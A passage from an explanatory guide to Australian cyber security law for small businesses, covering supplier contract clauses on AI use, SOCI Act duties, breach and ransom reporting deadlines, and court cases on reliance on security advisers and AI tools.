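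CPS 230, which took effect in July 2025, covers operational risk more broadly. Its strictest contract requirements apply to "material" arrangements, roughly those that a bank relies on for a critical operation or that expose it to a material operational risk. These contracts must cover matters such as control of data, audit access, subcontractors and termination, and must give APRA access to information about the service. Contracts that predated the standard had to comply by their next renewal or 1 July 2026, whichever came first. The marketing agency's contract probably isn't material, but a contract with a small company whose software processes the credit union's loan payments could well be.

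Federal agencies must follow the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's own security rules, and they pass parts of it on to contractors. In February 2025, for example, Home Affairs directed agencies to remove products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from government systems. An IT provider that managed an agency's laptops might have had to remove those products.

Defence has a separate scheme, the Defence Industry Security Program. A business generally must be a member to handle classified material, and Defence can make membership a condition of other contracts. Members must meet standards for governance, staff, premises and cyber security, which can be a lot of work for a ten-person engineering firm with one Defence customer.

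The exact terms vary, but clauses on AI, data location and audit tend to look like this:

| Subject | What the customer typically asks for | How a small supplier can breach it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Written approval before AI handles the customer's data or changes its systems, no training on that data, and a person responsible for the results | A software update turns on an AI assistant |
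| Data location | Storage, backups and remote access only from Australia or approved countries | The AI tool stores data in Sydney but sends prompts to a model overseas |
| Audit | Access to records, test results or certificates, and sometimes the right to inspect | The AI supplier keeps the logs for only 30 days or won't release them |

These promises are hard to keep if the firm's suppliers haven't made matching ones. A small IT provider might promise a bank that its auditors can inspect every subcontractor, then sign up online for an AI tool whose standard terms allow no inspections. The provider would breach its contract as soon as it used the tool on the bank's work, even if the tool never made a mistake. The provider should compare the two sets of terms before using the tool, and ask the bank for a written exception where they don't match. The bank may accept an independent security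 certificate in place of an inspection.

A firm with several large customers may also have to answer similar questions in several formats. In the Slay review's survey, 55.6% of respondents reported overlap between the SOCI Act and other frameworks. The review named CPS 230, CPS 234 and the defence program among the main areas of duplication. The Department of Home Affairs acknowledges that repeated assessments are a burden, especially for small and medium suppliers, and proposes letting operators rely on a recognised certificate if it is current and covers the relevant service. Because the certificate would also cost money, the proposal would help a supplier with eight such customers much more than a supplier with one. Being assessed would not in itself bring a supplier under the Act.

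### Smart devices: a duty that does bind small sellers

Since 4 March 2026, security standards under the Cyber Security Act 2024 have applied to most consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as cameras, doorbells, televisions and baby monitors. The rules exclude computers, tablets and smartphones, as well as medical products and road vehicles. Manufacturers must:

- avoid shared default passwords, so that each device has its own password or the user sets one
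- publish a way for people to report security flaws
- publish how long the device will get security updates.

Small businesses are not exempt. A shop must not supply Australian consumers with a covered device that it knows, or should know, fails the standards. It must also supply the device with the manufacturer's statement of compliance and keep a copy for five years.

A small importer may have to do more because the Cyber Security Act takes its definition of "manufacturer" from the Australian Consumer Law. That definition can include a business that sells goods under its own brand, or one that imports goods when the maker has no place of business in Australia. Someone who imports 200 unbranded cameras from an overseas factory and sells them online could therefore have to prepare the statement and make sure that the cameras meet the standards. The importer should get evidence of compliance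 from the factory before paying for the shipment.

Home Affairs can issue a compliance notice, then a stop notice, then a recall notice, and the minister can publicly name a business that ignores a recall. For a small importer, recalling a whole shipment could be worse than a modest fine.

An IT provider that sells a client a household-type security camera can also be a supplier under these rules, but one that sells only access to an AI chatbot or email filter isn't supplying a device. The standards don't test the quality of any AI inside a device, so a compliant camera could still fail to recognise an intruder.

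### A nine-person IT provider and a water utility

Suppose a regional water utility serves 130,000 water connections, which makes its network a critical infrastructure asset. A nine-person IT provider manages the utility's staff accounts, firewalls and backups. In January 2027 the provider starts using an AI agent to investigate alerts, lock accounts and change firewall rules. It gives the agent the same administrator access as its technicians.

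The utility is the responsible entity because it holds the water licence. The next table assumes that the provider's contract includes clauses like those described above. Without them, most of the entries in the last column would be requests rather than contractual obligations.

| Matter | The utility's duty by statute | The provider's duty by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Using the agent | Manage the risk in its program, with the new emerging-technology risks covered by 10 June 2027 | Get approval before using the agent on the utility's systems |
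| Choosing suppliers | Assess each major supplier by 10 June 2028 | Answer the assessment, and name the AI supplier and any company whose model it uses |
| Access | Address the risks of misused credentials and overseas access by 10 June 2027 | Give the agent its own account, limit its permissions and disclose where it runs |
| Logs | Have central logging and monitoring of access by 10 June 2028 | Send the agent's logs to the utility and keep them for the agreed period |
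| The government register | Keep details of the operating arrangements current | Tell the utility when those arrangements change |
| Incidents | Report those that the Act covers | Tell the utility promptly and help it investigate |

The utility's program must cover the agent even in the year before the later deadlines, because the original rules already require it to deal with cyber and supply-chain hazards. An outside company's software with administrator access is plainly such a hazard.

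If an old contract doesn't mention AI, the provider may be able to start using the agent without asking the utility, which would still have to manage a risk it didn't know about. The utility should ask its suppliers now what AI they use, rather than wait until their contracts are due for renewal.

The stricter rules also require background checks for "critical workers", a term that can include contractors with access to an asset's critical components. The Act defines a critical worker as an individual, so an AI agent can't be one. A technician might therefore need a background check before changing a setting that an agent could change without one. The utility can prevent this by refusing the agent access to critical components, or by requiring someone who has passed the check to approve the agent's actions on them.

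The agent could also undermine the separation between the utility's office network and the systems that run its pumps. If one administrator account works on both, an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to move between them. The provider could use the agent only on the office network, where most suspicious emails and logins appear.

#### Does the Act bind the provider too?

The provider might become a responsible entity by holding the utility's data, but not merely by using an AI agent. It could meet the data storage test if it keeps the utility's network maps and control settings on a backup server that it owns and uses mainly for the utility. It could also meet the test if it runs the agent on a dedicated server to analyse that information. Moving the backups to a server that the utility owns would probably avoid this, because the Act can treat that server as part of the utility's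 own asset.

The provider is also likely to be a "managed service provider" under the Act, which includes anyone who manages an aspect of a critical infrastructure asset or part of one. That makes it a "relevant entity" but doesn't by itself require it to have a risk program. In a serious incident, the government can direct a relevant entity to hand over information or take action if the minister authorises it. The provider should therefore know how to stop the agent quickly and keep its records.

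The July proposals would go further by creating a class of "relevant operators". Lander & Rogers' *SOCI Act 2026 reforms* (2026), written for IT contractors, explains that the test would depend on what a provider can do in practice, whatever its contract calls it. The provider would qualify if it could configure, disable or materially influence a critical function and the utility depended on it for that. It would then have to register, cooperate with the utility's compliance, and tell the utility about events that could materially affect the network. It would also have to avoid doing anything it knew, or ought to have known, would materially compromise the network. The government could seek penalties directly from the provider for breaching these duties.

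The Department of Home Affairs expects the proposal to affect mainly medium and large providers, but the proposed test has no minimum size. The test generally excludes providers that only monitor systems and have no authority to act. A small provider that only monitors a utility's alerts could lose that exclusion by adding an agent that can change critical systems. The proposal's examples of compromising an asset include unsafe configuration changes, so a provider that gave its agent administrator access, with nobody checking the agent's work, would struggle to defend itself by saying the agent made the change.

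## What must a firm report after a cyber incident, and how quickly?

When a small Australian firm has to report a cyber attack, it is usually because someone got hold of personal information, because the firm paid a ransom, or because a contract or insurance policy requires it. Not every attack has to be reported. A café outside the Privacy Act that loses its booking system for a day and pays no ransom may have nothing it must report, though it can still ask ASD's ACSC for help. One attack can trigger several of these duties at different times, and a report to one body generally doesn't satisfy the others.

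### Data breaches

The Privacy Act's notifiable data breach scheme applies to information that the Act requires a firm to secure. An otherwise exempt café would therefore have to notify a serious leak of its employees' tax file numbers, but not a leak of its loyalty list.

The OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) Scheme* defines a data breach as unauthorised access to or disclosure of personal information, or its loss. The firm must notify if a reasonable person in its position would conclude that the breach is likely to cause serious harm to at least one person, and the firm hasn't been able to prevent that harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, emotional, financial or reputational, and "likely" means more probable than not. Relevant factors include the kind of information, who has it, how long it was exposed and whether strong encryption protects it.

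Serious harm to at least one person is also more likely when a breach affects more people. If each of 2,000 customers independently has a one in 1,000 chance of serious harm, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will suffer it. The OAIC accepts this reasoning and suggests it may be prudent to assume serious harm is likely when a breach affects a very large number of people.

Quick action can remove the duty to notify. In one of the OAIC's examples, a firm emails a file by mistake to a business it knows and trusts, then confirms that the business has deleted the file unread. A thief's promise to delete stolen data is much less reliable.

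The scheme's 30-day limit applies only to assessing a suspected breach. A firm with reasonable grounds to suspect a notifiable breach must assess it quickly, taking all reasonable steps to finish within 30 calendar days after the day it became aware of those grounds. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a notifiable breach has happened, it must give the OAIC a statement and tell the people affected as soon as practicable, even if the 30 days have not ended.

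The statement must identify the firm, describe the breach and the kinds of information involved, and recommend what people should do. The firm can notify everyone whose information was involved or only those at risk of serious harm. If neither is practicable, it must publish the statement on its website and publicise it.

When two firms hold the same records, such as a bookkeeper and its cloud provider, one can assess the breach and notify for both. If neither notifies, both may have broken the law. The OAIC suggests that the firm with the closest relationship to the people affected should tell them.

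Failing to assess or notify is an interference with privacy, and the Federal Court has penalised Australian Clinical Labs over a poor assessment. The maximum penalty for an interference that isn't serious has risen from $660,000 to $728,000, because a penalty unit has been worth $364 since 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). For companies, the maximum is generally five times that amount.

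### Ransom payments

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a firm's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Many attackers also threaten to publish data they have copied. Under the *Cyber Security Act 2024* (Australian Government, 2024), some businesses that pay must report the payment within 72 hours. If someone else, such as a professional negotiator, pays on their behalf, these businesses must report the payment within 72 hours of learning of it.

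The duty applies to a business whose turnover in the previous financial year exceeded $3 million. If the business operated for only part of that year, the threshold is reduced proportionally under the Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Ransomware Payment Reporting) Rules 2025* (2025). The Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active* gives the example of a start-up that took $1.2 million in the last 73 days of the year. Its threshold is 73/365 of $3 million, or $600,000, so it must report. The factsheet gives the full-year threshold as "$3 million or more", but the Act says "exceeds", so a firm with turnover of exactly $3 million is not covered.

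The ransom test differs from the one in the Privacy Act. A physiotherapist with $250,000 in turnover must notify serious data breaches but doesn't have to report a ransom payment. A firm whose turnover was $3.1 million five years ago and is now $2 million is in the same position, because the ransom test uses only the previous year's turnover. But a business responsible for a critical infrastructure asset that is subject to incident reporting must report a ransom payment whatever its turnover.

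The duty to report ransom payments has no minimum amount, according to MinterEllison's *Mandatory ransomware payment reporting obligations in force*, and it covers gifts and services as well as money. A firm that refuses to pay has no ransom payment to report.

The firm submits the report through a form on ASD's website. The report must cover the attack and its effect on the firm and its customers, the malware and weaknesses involved, the demand, the payment, and any negotiations. The firm only has to include what it knows or can find out by reasonable search or enquiry within the 72 hours. The maximum penalty for not reporting is 60 penalty units, now $21,840, before the multiplier for companies. Home Affairs focused on education until the end of 2025 and has taken a more active approach to enforcement since January 2026.

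### Attacks on critical infrastructure

The SOCI Act sets the shortest deadline. The responsible entity for an asset subject to incident reporting has 12 hours to report a cyber security incident that has a significant impact on the asset's availability. Broadly, an impact is significant if the incident materially disrupts an essential service. The entity has 72 hours to report an incident with a lesser but relevant impact, such as one that compromises confidential information about the asset. Each period starts when the entity becomes aware of the incident and its impact.

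The reports generally go to ASD. The entity can report by phone, but must follow up in writing within 84 hours for the more serious kind of incident and 48 hours for the other. The maximum penalty for failing to report is 50 penalty units ($18,200) before the multiplier.

Few small firms are responsible entities, but their customers may be. If the nine-person IT provider in the earlier example finds that an attacker has shut down the water utility's control systems, the utility has to make the report. A contract that gives the provider two days to tell the utility would be of little use. The two should agree that the provider will phone within an hour or so, even if it knows almost nothing yet.

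An operator that pays a ransom may have to report the incident under one Act and the payment under the other. Mellis and Richardson (2025) note in *New ransomware payment reporting obligations in Australia* that Home Affairs acknowledged this overlap.

### Contracts and insurers

Contract deadlines can be shorter than those set by law and may apply at a lower threshold, such as any suspected incident. A supplier to a bank might have to report within 24 hours, because the bank must itself notify APRA of a material incident within 72 hours.

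LegalVision's *Notifiable Data Breaches scheme* advises settling in the contract who decides whether serious harm is likely, who carries out the assessment and who pays for it. It suggests that customers of IT companies require the supplier to tell them about any possible breach and let them control notices to the OAIC and affected people. A small firm usually can't negotiate these terms for a standard AI product, but it can ask its IT provider to include them in their contract.

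Cyber insurance policies commonly require the firm to notify the insurer promptly and get its consent before paying a ransom or hiring its own investigators. The owner should keep the policy number and the insurer's emergency phone number on paper, because ransomware may lock digital copies.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty or other consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
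| Assess a data breach | Reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm is likely | All reasonable steps to finish within 30 calendar days | Nobody, but the firm should keep a record | $728,000, or far more if serious |
| Notify a data breach | Reasonable grounds to believe serious harm is likely | As soon as practicable | OAIC and affected people | $728,000, or far more if serious |
| Report a ransom payment | A covered business pays, or learns that someone paid for it | 72 hours | ASD | $21,840 |
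| Report a critical SOCI incident | Awareness of a significant impact on the asset's availability | 12 hours | Generally ASD | $18,200 |
| Report another SOCI incident | Awareness of a relevant impact on the asset | 72 hours | Generally ASD | $18,200 |
| Notify a customer | Set by the contract | Set by the contract, sometimes 24 hours | The customer | Damages or loss of the contract |
| Notify an insurer | Set by the policy | Often as soon as practicable | The insurer | A smaller payout or a dispute |

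The dollar penalties are the basic maximums, without the multiplier for companies.

### What the government may do with a ransom report

Under the Cyber Security Act, agencies may use a firm's ransom report only for listed purposes, such as helping the firm, responding to cyber incidents, advising ministers and intelligence work. They can't use it to investigate the firm or take enforcement action against it under most other laws. For example, if an online shop reports that the attacker got in through an administrator account without multi-factor authentication, the OAIC can't use that report to investigate whether the shop had taken reasonable steps to secure its customers' information.

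The report also isn't admissible against the firm in most court and tribunal proceedings. Giving it to the government doesn't waive legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The firm isn't liable for damages for anything it does in good faith to comply with the reporting duty.

These protections have large gaps:

- Agencies may use the report to investigate a crime by the firm, even though a prosecutor generally couldn't put the report itself in evidence. This matters because paying a person or group under Australian sanctions can be an offence.
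- The government can take action over a missing or late ransom report, or one containing false or misleading information.
- The limits on admissibility don't apply in a royal commission or a coroner's inquiry.
- They don't cover the same facts if an agency gets them another way. The OAIC can ask the shop directly how the attacker got in, and a customer who sues can seek the shop's own records through the court.
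- Information that a firm gives the government in a SOCI incident report falls outside the ransom report restrictions, even if it is identical.

A data breach statement doesn't get this protection either, so the OAIC can investigate a firm on the basis of the firm's own statement.

Similar limits apply to information that a business voluntarily gives the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major incidents. This voluntary scheme is mainly for incidents that threaten national interests or seriously concern the public, so few small firms will use it.

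### When AI causes the breach

An employee who pastes client records into a public chatbot may cause a data breach even though no attacker is involved. Pasting the records discloses them to the chatbot's owner, and the disclosure is unauthorised if the Privacy Act doesn't permit it, even if the employee made an honest mistake.

The firm must still consider whether serious harm is likely. A chatbot company is a less dangerous recipient than a thief, and a list of first names and suburbs probably wouldn't meet the test. A file of passport scans or psychological reports needs a proper assessment. The employee should tell the owner immediately, note what they uploaded and when, and then delete the conversation. The firm should also ask the chatbot company whether it kept a copy or used the material for training. A firm with a free account may never get an answer, so it can't rely on deletion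 as confidently as the firm in the OAIC's example.

A small firm may also have to report a breach at its AI supplier. If the firm discloses customer records to an overseas supplier under the ordinary rule in APP 8, the Act treats the firm as still holding them. An attack on a supplier in the United States could therefore require a ten-person firm in Ballarat to assess the breach and notify its customers.

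### An AI summary doesn't complete an assessment

After an attack, an AI security tool may report that it found no sign of stolen data. This is useful, but the firm needs to know which records the tool examined. If the firm never logged downloads, or the attacker deleted the logs, the tool could find nothing even if the attacker took a lot of data. The tool could also have misread the logs or made up its answer.

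Unauthorised access is a data breach even if no data leaves the network. A thief can read a customer's medical history on a screen, or photograph it, without downloading a file.

The OAIC suggests that a firm choose someone to run the assessment, investigate what information was affected and who may have seen it, and then decide whether serious harm is likely. AI can help investigate by searching thousands of log entries. A person should check its findings against the original logs, consider what the logs couldn't have recorded, and make the decision. If nobody at the firm can read the logs, the firm should pay its IT provider to check them.

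It is less clear when a firm becomes "aware" of a suspected breach that only its AI tool has noticed. The OAIC treats awareness as a question of fact and says a firm shouldn't delay until its chief executive finds out. An owner who is asleep when an alert arrives probably isn't aware of the suspected breach yet. But an owner who leaves alerts unread for three weeks would struggle to argue that the 30 days hadn't started, particularly as the OAIC expects firms to have systems that bring suspected breaches to the right person promptly.

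### Keeping the AI's records

The OAIC recommends documenting both the assessment and its outcome. No reporting rule specifically mentions AI conversations, but if a firm relied on one, it will need that conversation to show what it knew and why it acted. The same records may matter in a dispute with the AI supplier or an insurer. The firm should save:

- each prompt and the full answer, with the date, time and name of the tool
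- the logs or files that the AI had access to
- the agent's log of every action it took, including any that a person approved
- a note of who checked the answer and what they decided.

Screenshots are better than nothing, but an exported file is easier to search and harder to dispute. The firm should export conversations and logs on the first day, because suppliers may delete them automatically. It should also turn off its own automatic deletion and stop the agent from cleaning up the affected computers until someone has copied the evidence.

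These records can hurt the firm as well as help it. A court may order the firm to produce a conversation in which the owner asked a chatbot how to avoid telling customers. An owner who wants confidential advice about liability should ring a lawyer.

### Proposed: 72 hours to notify a data breach

None of the changes in this part is law. Under the 2026 draft privacy Bill, a firm would have 72 hours to give the OAIC a statement after becoming aware of reasonable grounds to believe that a notifiable breach had happened. The Attorney-General's Department says the 30-day assessment period would remain, so suspicion alone wouldn't start the 72 hours.

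If the firm couldn't finish the statement in time, it could send an incomplete one that identified and explained the gaps. As soon as practicable, it would have to supply the missing details and correct any material errors, including any copied from an AI's account of the attack. The firm would have to notify affected people at the same time as the OAIC if practicable, and tell them about later additions and corrections. Missing the 72-hour deadline could lead to an infringement notice.

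The draft would also require a firm to take reasonable steps to prevent or reduce harm as soon as practicable after it suspects any data breach, even one too minor to notify. The department gives disabling a stolen account as one example. A firm that let its AI tool investigate for three days while the stolen password still worked would probably breach this duty. A separate duty would require firms to make reasonable preparations, which for a small firm might mean a short response plan tested once a year.

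Another proposal would change when using a chatbot counts as disclosing information. Under the Attorney-General's Department's draft, a firm would disclose information whenever it made that information accessible to another person or body, even if the firm kept some control over it. Giving an AI supplier's staff access to client emails would then clearly be a disclosure, though not necessarily an unauthorised one.

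### An online shop's timeline

Suppose an online wine shop had turnover of $3.4 million in 2025–26. It keeps scans of 2,000 customers' driver's licences as proof of age. It also sells through a marketplace whose contract requires notice of any suspected breach within 24 hours. The shop isn't responsible for critical infrastructure, so the SOCI deadlines don't apply.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Which deadlines start or end |
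|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February, 8 am | Staff find the order system locked and a note from attackers who claim to have copied the customer database | The 30-day assessment period and the marketplace's 24 hours start; the owner rings the insurer |
| Tuesday 2 February, 8 am | The owner has already emailed the marketplace | The marketplace's 24 hours end |
| Tuesday 2 February, 11 am | The AI security tool produces a summary saying that no data left | None; the assessment continues |
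| Thursday 4 February, 3 pm | The shop pays the ransom | The 72 hours for the ransom report start |
| Sunday 7 February, 3 pm | The owner has sent the report to ASD | The 72 hours end |
| Thursday 18 February, 10 am | A customer finds the licence scans online | The shop must now notify the OAIC and customers as soon as practicable |
| Sunday 21 February, 10 am | | Under the draft Bill only, the 72 hours for the OAIC statement would end |
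| Wednesday 3 March | | The original 30-day assessment period ends |

The ransom reporting deadline falls on a Sunday because the Act counts hours, not business days. The owner shouldn't state "no data left" as a fact in the report. It would be accurate to write, "Our AI tool found no sign of copying. We have not finished checking whether the attackers accessed customer records."

The shop may have had to notify its customers well before 18 February. The attackers had told it on the first day that they had the database, and licence scans are useful for identity fraud. If the IT provider had checked the firewall on Friday 5 February and found a large transfer to an unknown address, the shop would have had strong grounds that day to believe there was a notifiable breach. If nobody had checked, the AI's summary wouldn't excuse two weeks of waiting. The ransom wouldn't excuse the delay either,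 because the shop couldn't confirm that the thieves had deleted anything.

If the AI supplier deletes conversations after 14 days, Tuesday's summary would disappear on 16 February, two days before the scans surfaced. An owner who hadn't saved it would struggle to show the OAIC what the tool had reported or which logs it had examined.

By 18 February the shop has nothing left to assess on the main question, so it can't treat the 13 days until 3 March as extra time. It has email addresses for all 2,000 customers and can't tell whose scans people have already downloaded, so it should email everyone, ideally that day or the next. The email should say that the thieves took driver's licence scans, and explain how to ask the state licensing authority about a replacement and what to do if someone applies for credit in the customer's name.

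## Is a firm answerable when it follows AI advice that proves wrong?

The owner of the wine shop followed an AI summary that was wrong about stolen data. A firm that does this is generally answerable for its actions, because the law treats the summary as information the firm chose to act on. But a wrong decision doesn't automatically make the firm liable. Under most of the relevant law, liability depends on whether the firm took reasonable care, which can include using a tool or an adviser.

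No Australian court appears to have decided a case about failed AI security advice. Small disputes usually settle, and tribunals publish only some of their decisions, so a few such disputes may have gone unnoticed. The closest authority is about a large company that relied too heavily on human advisers.

### The Australian Clinical Labs case

Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company with about 5,400 staff, bought the assets of a smaller one, Medlab, on 19 December 2021. According to Justice Halley's judgment in the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025), the Medlab computers it acquired had weak login checks and no file encryption, one server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting, and the firewalls kept only an hour of records.

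By 25 February 2022 a criminal group called Quantum had attacked Medlab's systems with ransomware. The Medlab team leader in charge of the response had not been trained to handle an attack. Clinical Labs called in StickmanCyber, a security firm it already used. That night StickmanCyber advised that the threat to publish data was "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had been lost.

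StickmanCyber spent 44.5 hours on the investigation and reported on 2 March. It had monitored only three of at least 127 affected computers. It had reviewed one firewall log, which it opened about four hours after someone first downloaded the ransom demand. The firewalls kept only an hour of records, so the most useful entries were probably gone by then. It had not looked into whether Quantum usually stole data.

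By 21 March Clinical Labs had decided that it didn't have a notifiable breach. Four days later ASD's ACSC warned the company that Medlab might be a ransomware victim, and the company replied that it did not believe any data had left its systems. On 16 June ASD's ACSC told the company that about 80 gigabytes of Medlab data seemed to be online. The thieves had taken the information of more than 223,000 people, including health and financial details and passport numbers. Clinical Labs gave the OAIC a statement on 10 July.

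| Breach of the Privacy Act | Main failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking reasonable steps to protect personal information | Weak controls on Medlab's systems, and too much reliance on outside providers | $4.2 million |
| Not properly assessing a suspected data breach | Relying solely on an investigation it knew was limited | $800,000 |
| Not notifying the OAIC as soon as practicable | Taking 24 days when two or three would have been enough | $800,000 |

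The company also paid $400,000 towards the OAIC's costs. The $5.8 million was the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act. In theory the maximum for the first breach alone was about $495 billion, because the judge counted a separate contravention for each person affected. The penalty was lower because the company had cooperated, apologised and admitted the breaches, had no previous contraventions, and had begun improving its security before the attack. The conduct also predated much higher maximum penalties, which took effect on 13 December 2022, according to the OAIC's *Australian Clinical Labs ordered to pay penalties in relation to Medlab Pathology*.

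Justice Halley made two findings about reliance that matter for AI. The first was that a business can't meet a duty to take reasonable steps just by handing the job to someone else. The second was that it was unreasonable for Clinical Labs to rely solely on StickmanCyber's advice, because it knew how little StickmanCyber had examined. MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* takes the case to mean that companies can't avoid liability merely by relying on outside providers. That is right, but the second finding depended on what Clinical Labs knew. A firm that hires a competent investigator and has no reason to doubt the scope of the work is in a much better position.

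The company and the OAIC had agreed on the facts and the penalty, so nobody argued in court that the reliance was reasonable. Another judge could take a different view after a contested trial.

### If the adviser is software

Clinical Labs would probably have been in a weaker position if it had relied on an AI tool instead of StickmanCyber, a specialist business whose staff put in more than a week's work. An AI summary may take ten seconds, and ASD publicly warns small firms that AI outputs can be wrong.

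It is less clear what the owner of a small firm knows about the limits of a summary. If the summary shows that the tool checked three of nine mailboxes, the owner is in much the same position as Clinical Labs. If it says only "no sign of data theft", the owner may have no idea what the tool examined. Not knowing is unlikely to be a good excuse, because the test is what a reasonable business would have done, and the owner could have asked the tool or the IT provider which records were checked.

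Reassuring advice also doesn't cancel out other evidence. Justice Halley found that by 2 March Clinical Labs knew enough to make a reasonable person suspect a serious breach, despite StickmanCyber's advice to the contrary. The same reasoning would apply to the wine shop, which had the attackers' note as well as the AI's summary.

A small firm's size counts in its favour. The judge said that which steps are reasonable depends on circumstances including the size and sophistication of the business, the sensitivity of the information, the potential harm and the level of threat. Clinical Labs had revenue of almost $1 billion in the year of the attack. A court would probably let the nine-person bookkeeping practice leave the technical work to its IT provider, but still expect someone at the practice to ask what the provider, or its AI, had looked at.

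A firm takes on a separate risk if it repeats the AI's conclusion to its customers. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct in business, even when the business honestly believed what it said. A firm that tells customers "no data was taken" is making that claim itself, so the cautious wording suggested for the wine shop's ransom report would be safer here too.

### What ASIC's cases add

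ASIC has won three cyber security cases, all against companies that hold financial services licences. Licence holders must provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" and generally need adequate resources and risk management systems. Small licence holders are not exempt, but these duties don't apply to a café or an ordinary bookkeeper.

| Company | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
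| RI Advice (May 2022) | Nine incidents at its financial advisers' practices, and slow improvement afterwards | An expert review and $750,000 towards ASIC's costs, but no penalty |
| FIIG Securities (February 2026) | Inadequate security for more than four years, and the theft of about 385 gigabytes of data | A $2.5 million penalty, $500,000 in costs and a compliance program |
| Fortnum Private Wealth (October 2026) | Inadequate management of cyber risk across 81 to 94 advice practices | A $1.35 million penalty and $250,000 in costs |

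FIIG's case is the most useful for a firm with an AI security tool, because FIIG owned a detection tool and used it poorly. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026), FIIG admitted that it had installed the software on only some of its computers and servers, and that nobody with the right skills checked the alerts each day. Its nine to 14 IT staff lacked the expertise and the time. FIIG also never adjusted the software to stop flagging harmless activity. The bookkeeping practice, which gets about 225 false alarms a year, could easily make the same mistakes.

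The agreed standard was daily monitoring by a person with enough skill, training and experience to respond. It isn't clear whether a firm could meet that standard if an AI sorted the alerts and passed only a few to a person. FIIG's failures ended in June 2023, and the court had no reason to consider what newer tools can do. Paying an IT provider to review the alerts the AI passes on, and a sample of those it dismisses, would be much easier to defend than leaving everything to the software.

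FIIG also broke the law by not carrying out the controls in its own policies. Fortnum had introduced a cyber security policy in April 2021, as ASIC (2025) noted when it sued, but was still penalised. An owner who asks a chatbot for a security policy because an insurer wants one may get a document that promises quarterly access reviews and annual penetration tests (simulated attacks). If nobody does them, the document is evidence that the firm thought they were necessary and didn't do them, so a one-page policy that the firm follows is safer.

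Good security would have cost FIIG about $1.2 million over the period. The penalty, ASIC's costs and FIIG's clean-up came to about $4.5 million. The penalty alone was around 20% of FIIG's net assets.

Justice Derrington said in FIIG's case that a successful attack doesn't necessarily show a breach of the law, since it would be all but impossible to prevent every attack. Justice Rofe had similarly said in the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2022) that a business can reduce cyber risk to an acceptable level, but not to zero.

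The incidents in the RI Advice case happened at independently owned practices with ordinary problems, such as shared passwords, missing backups and out-of-date antivirus software. At one practice, a hacker used an adviser's email account to ask clients for money, and a client transferred about $50,000. ASIC sued RI Advice, which held the licence, rather than the practices. A small advice practice is therefore more likely to hear about its security from its licence holder than from ASIC.

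Brearley (2026) writes in *Fortnum Private Wealth handed AU$1.35m fine for cybersecurity failures* that ASIC sued Fortnum after the company itself had reported an attack on one of its representatives. Justice Black took Fortnum's cooperation into account. A penalty can be large even when few customers are affected. In *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach*, Martin (2026) reports on a case APRA brought after a hacker accessed 257 customer accounts.

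### When a customer sues for negligence

A customer who loses money will usually look first at the contract. A firm that provides a service normally has to use reasonable care, and it can't avoid that duty by blaming its software, because the customer's contract is with the firm. If the firm promised a particular result, such as reporting every suspected incident within 24 hours, and didn't deliver it, the firm may be in breach even if it was careful.

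People who have no contract with the firm may still be able to sue it for negligence. They have to prove that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss.

#### Did the firm owe a duty?

Courts are cautious about finding a duty of care when the loss is purely financial. In *Mobius Group v Inoteq* (2024), a hacker got into the email of Mobius, an electrical contractor, and sent its customer Inoteq new bank details. Inoteq paid the hacker more than $200,000 and argued that Mobius should have secured its email. The District Court of Western Australia found that Mobius owed no such duty, largely because Inoteq could have protected itself by confirming the new details over the phone. Inoteq had to pay Mobius the money it hadn't recovered.

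That reasoning is less helpful to the bookkeeping practice. Its clients' employees never chose the practice and can't check its security, and the practice knows it holds their bank details. These employees have a better argument for a duty than Inoteq did. Australian courts haven't settled whether a business owes such people a duty to keep thieves out of its systems.

#### Did it take reasonable care?

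Most states and territories have a similar statutory test. Under section 5B of the *Civil Liability Act 2002* in New South Wales, a firm is negligent for not taking a precaution only if the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and a reasonable person in its position would have taken the precaution. The court considers, among other things:

- how probable the harm was without the precaution
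- how serious it was likely to be
- how much of a burden the precaution would have been
- the social value of the activity that created the risk.

If the bookkeeping practice rang the person named in each of its 226 alerts a year, at two minutes a call, it would spend about seven and a half hours, or roughly $450 of staff time. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that the AI wrongly dismisses the year's one real intrusion as harmless, and that the thief could then divert $100,000 of clients' wages. If the calls always exposed the thief, they would prevent an average loss of $5,000 a year, about 11 times their cost.

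A judge wouldn't do this calculation, and the figures are only illustrative. But a firm would find it hard to argue that a two-minute call was too much trouble when someone had logged in to the payroll mailbox from overseas. It would have a stronger argument against paying a consultant $400 to investigate each alert, because that would cost about $90,000 a year.

A firm can fix the problem after an incident without doing much harm to its defence. In New South Wales, taking a precaution afterwards isn't in itself an admission of liability.

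#### Did the failure cause the loss?

To win damages, the customer has to show that the loss probably wouldn't have happened if the firm had taken care. In FIIG's case, the parties agreed only that better security would have increased the chance of detecting the attack and preventing some or all of the downloads. That was enough for a penalty, which doesn't depend on proof of loss, but might not be enough for damages.

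A wrong AI summary creates the same difficulty. If the thief had copied every email by 2.30 am, an owner who misread the alert at 7.30 am didn't cause the copying. The owner's mistake may still have caused a later loss, such as a payment that the thief diverted at noon. The outcome of the case could therefore depend on when the logs show each event happened.

### How voluntary guidance becomes evidence

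Australian legislation sets no detailed cyber security standards for businesses generally, as LSJ's *Application of s 912A(1) Corporations Act and cybersecurity obligations* points out, so courts apply broad tests such as "adequate" and "reasonable". Official guidance helps to clarify what those tests require.

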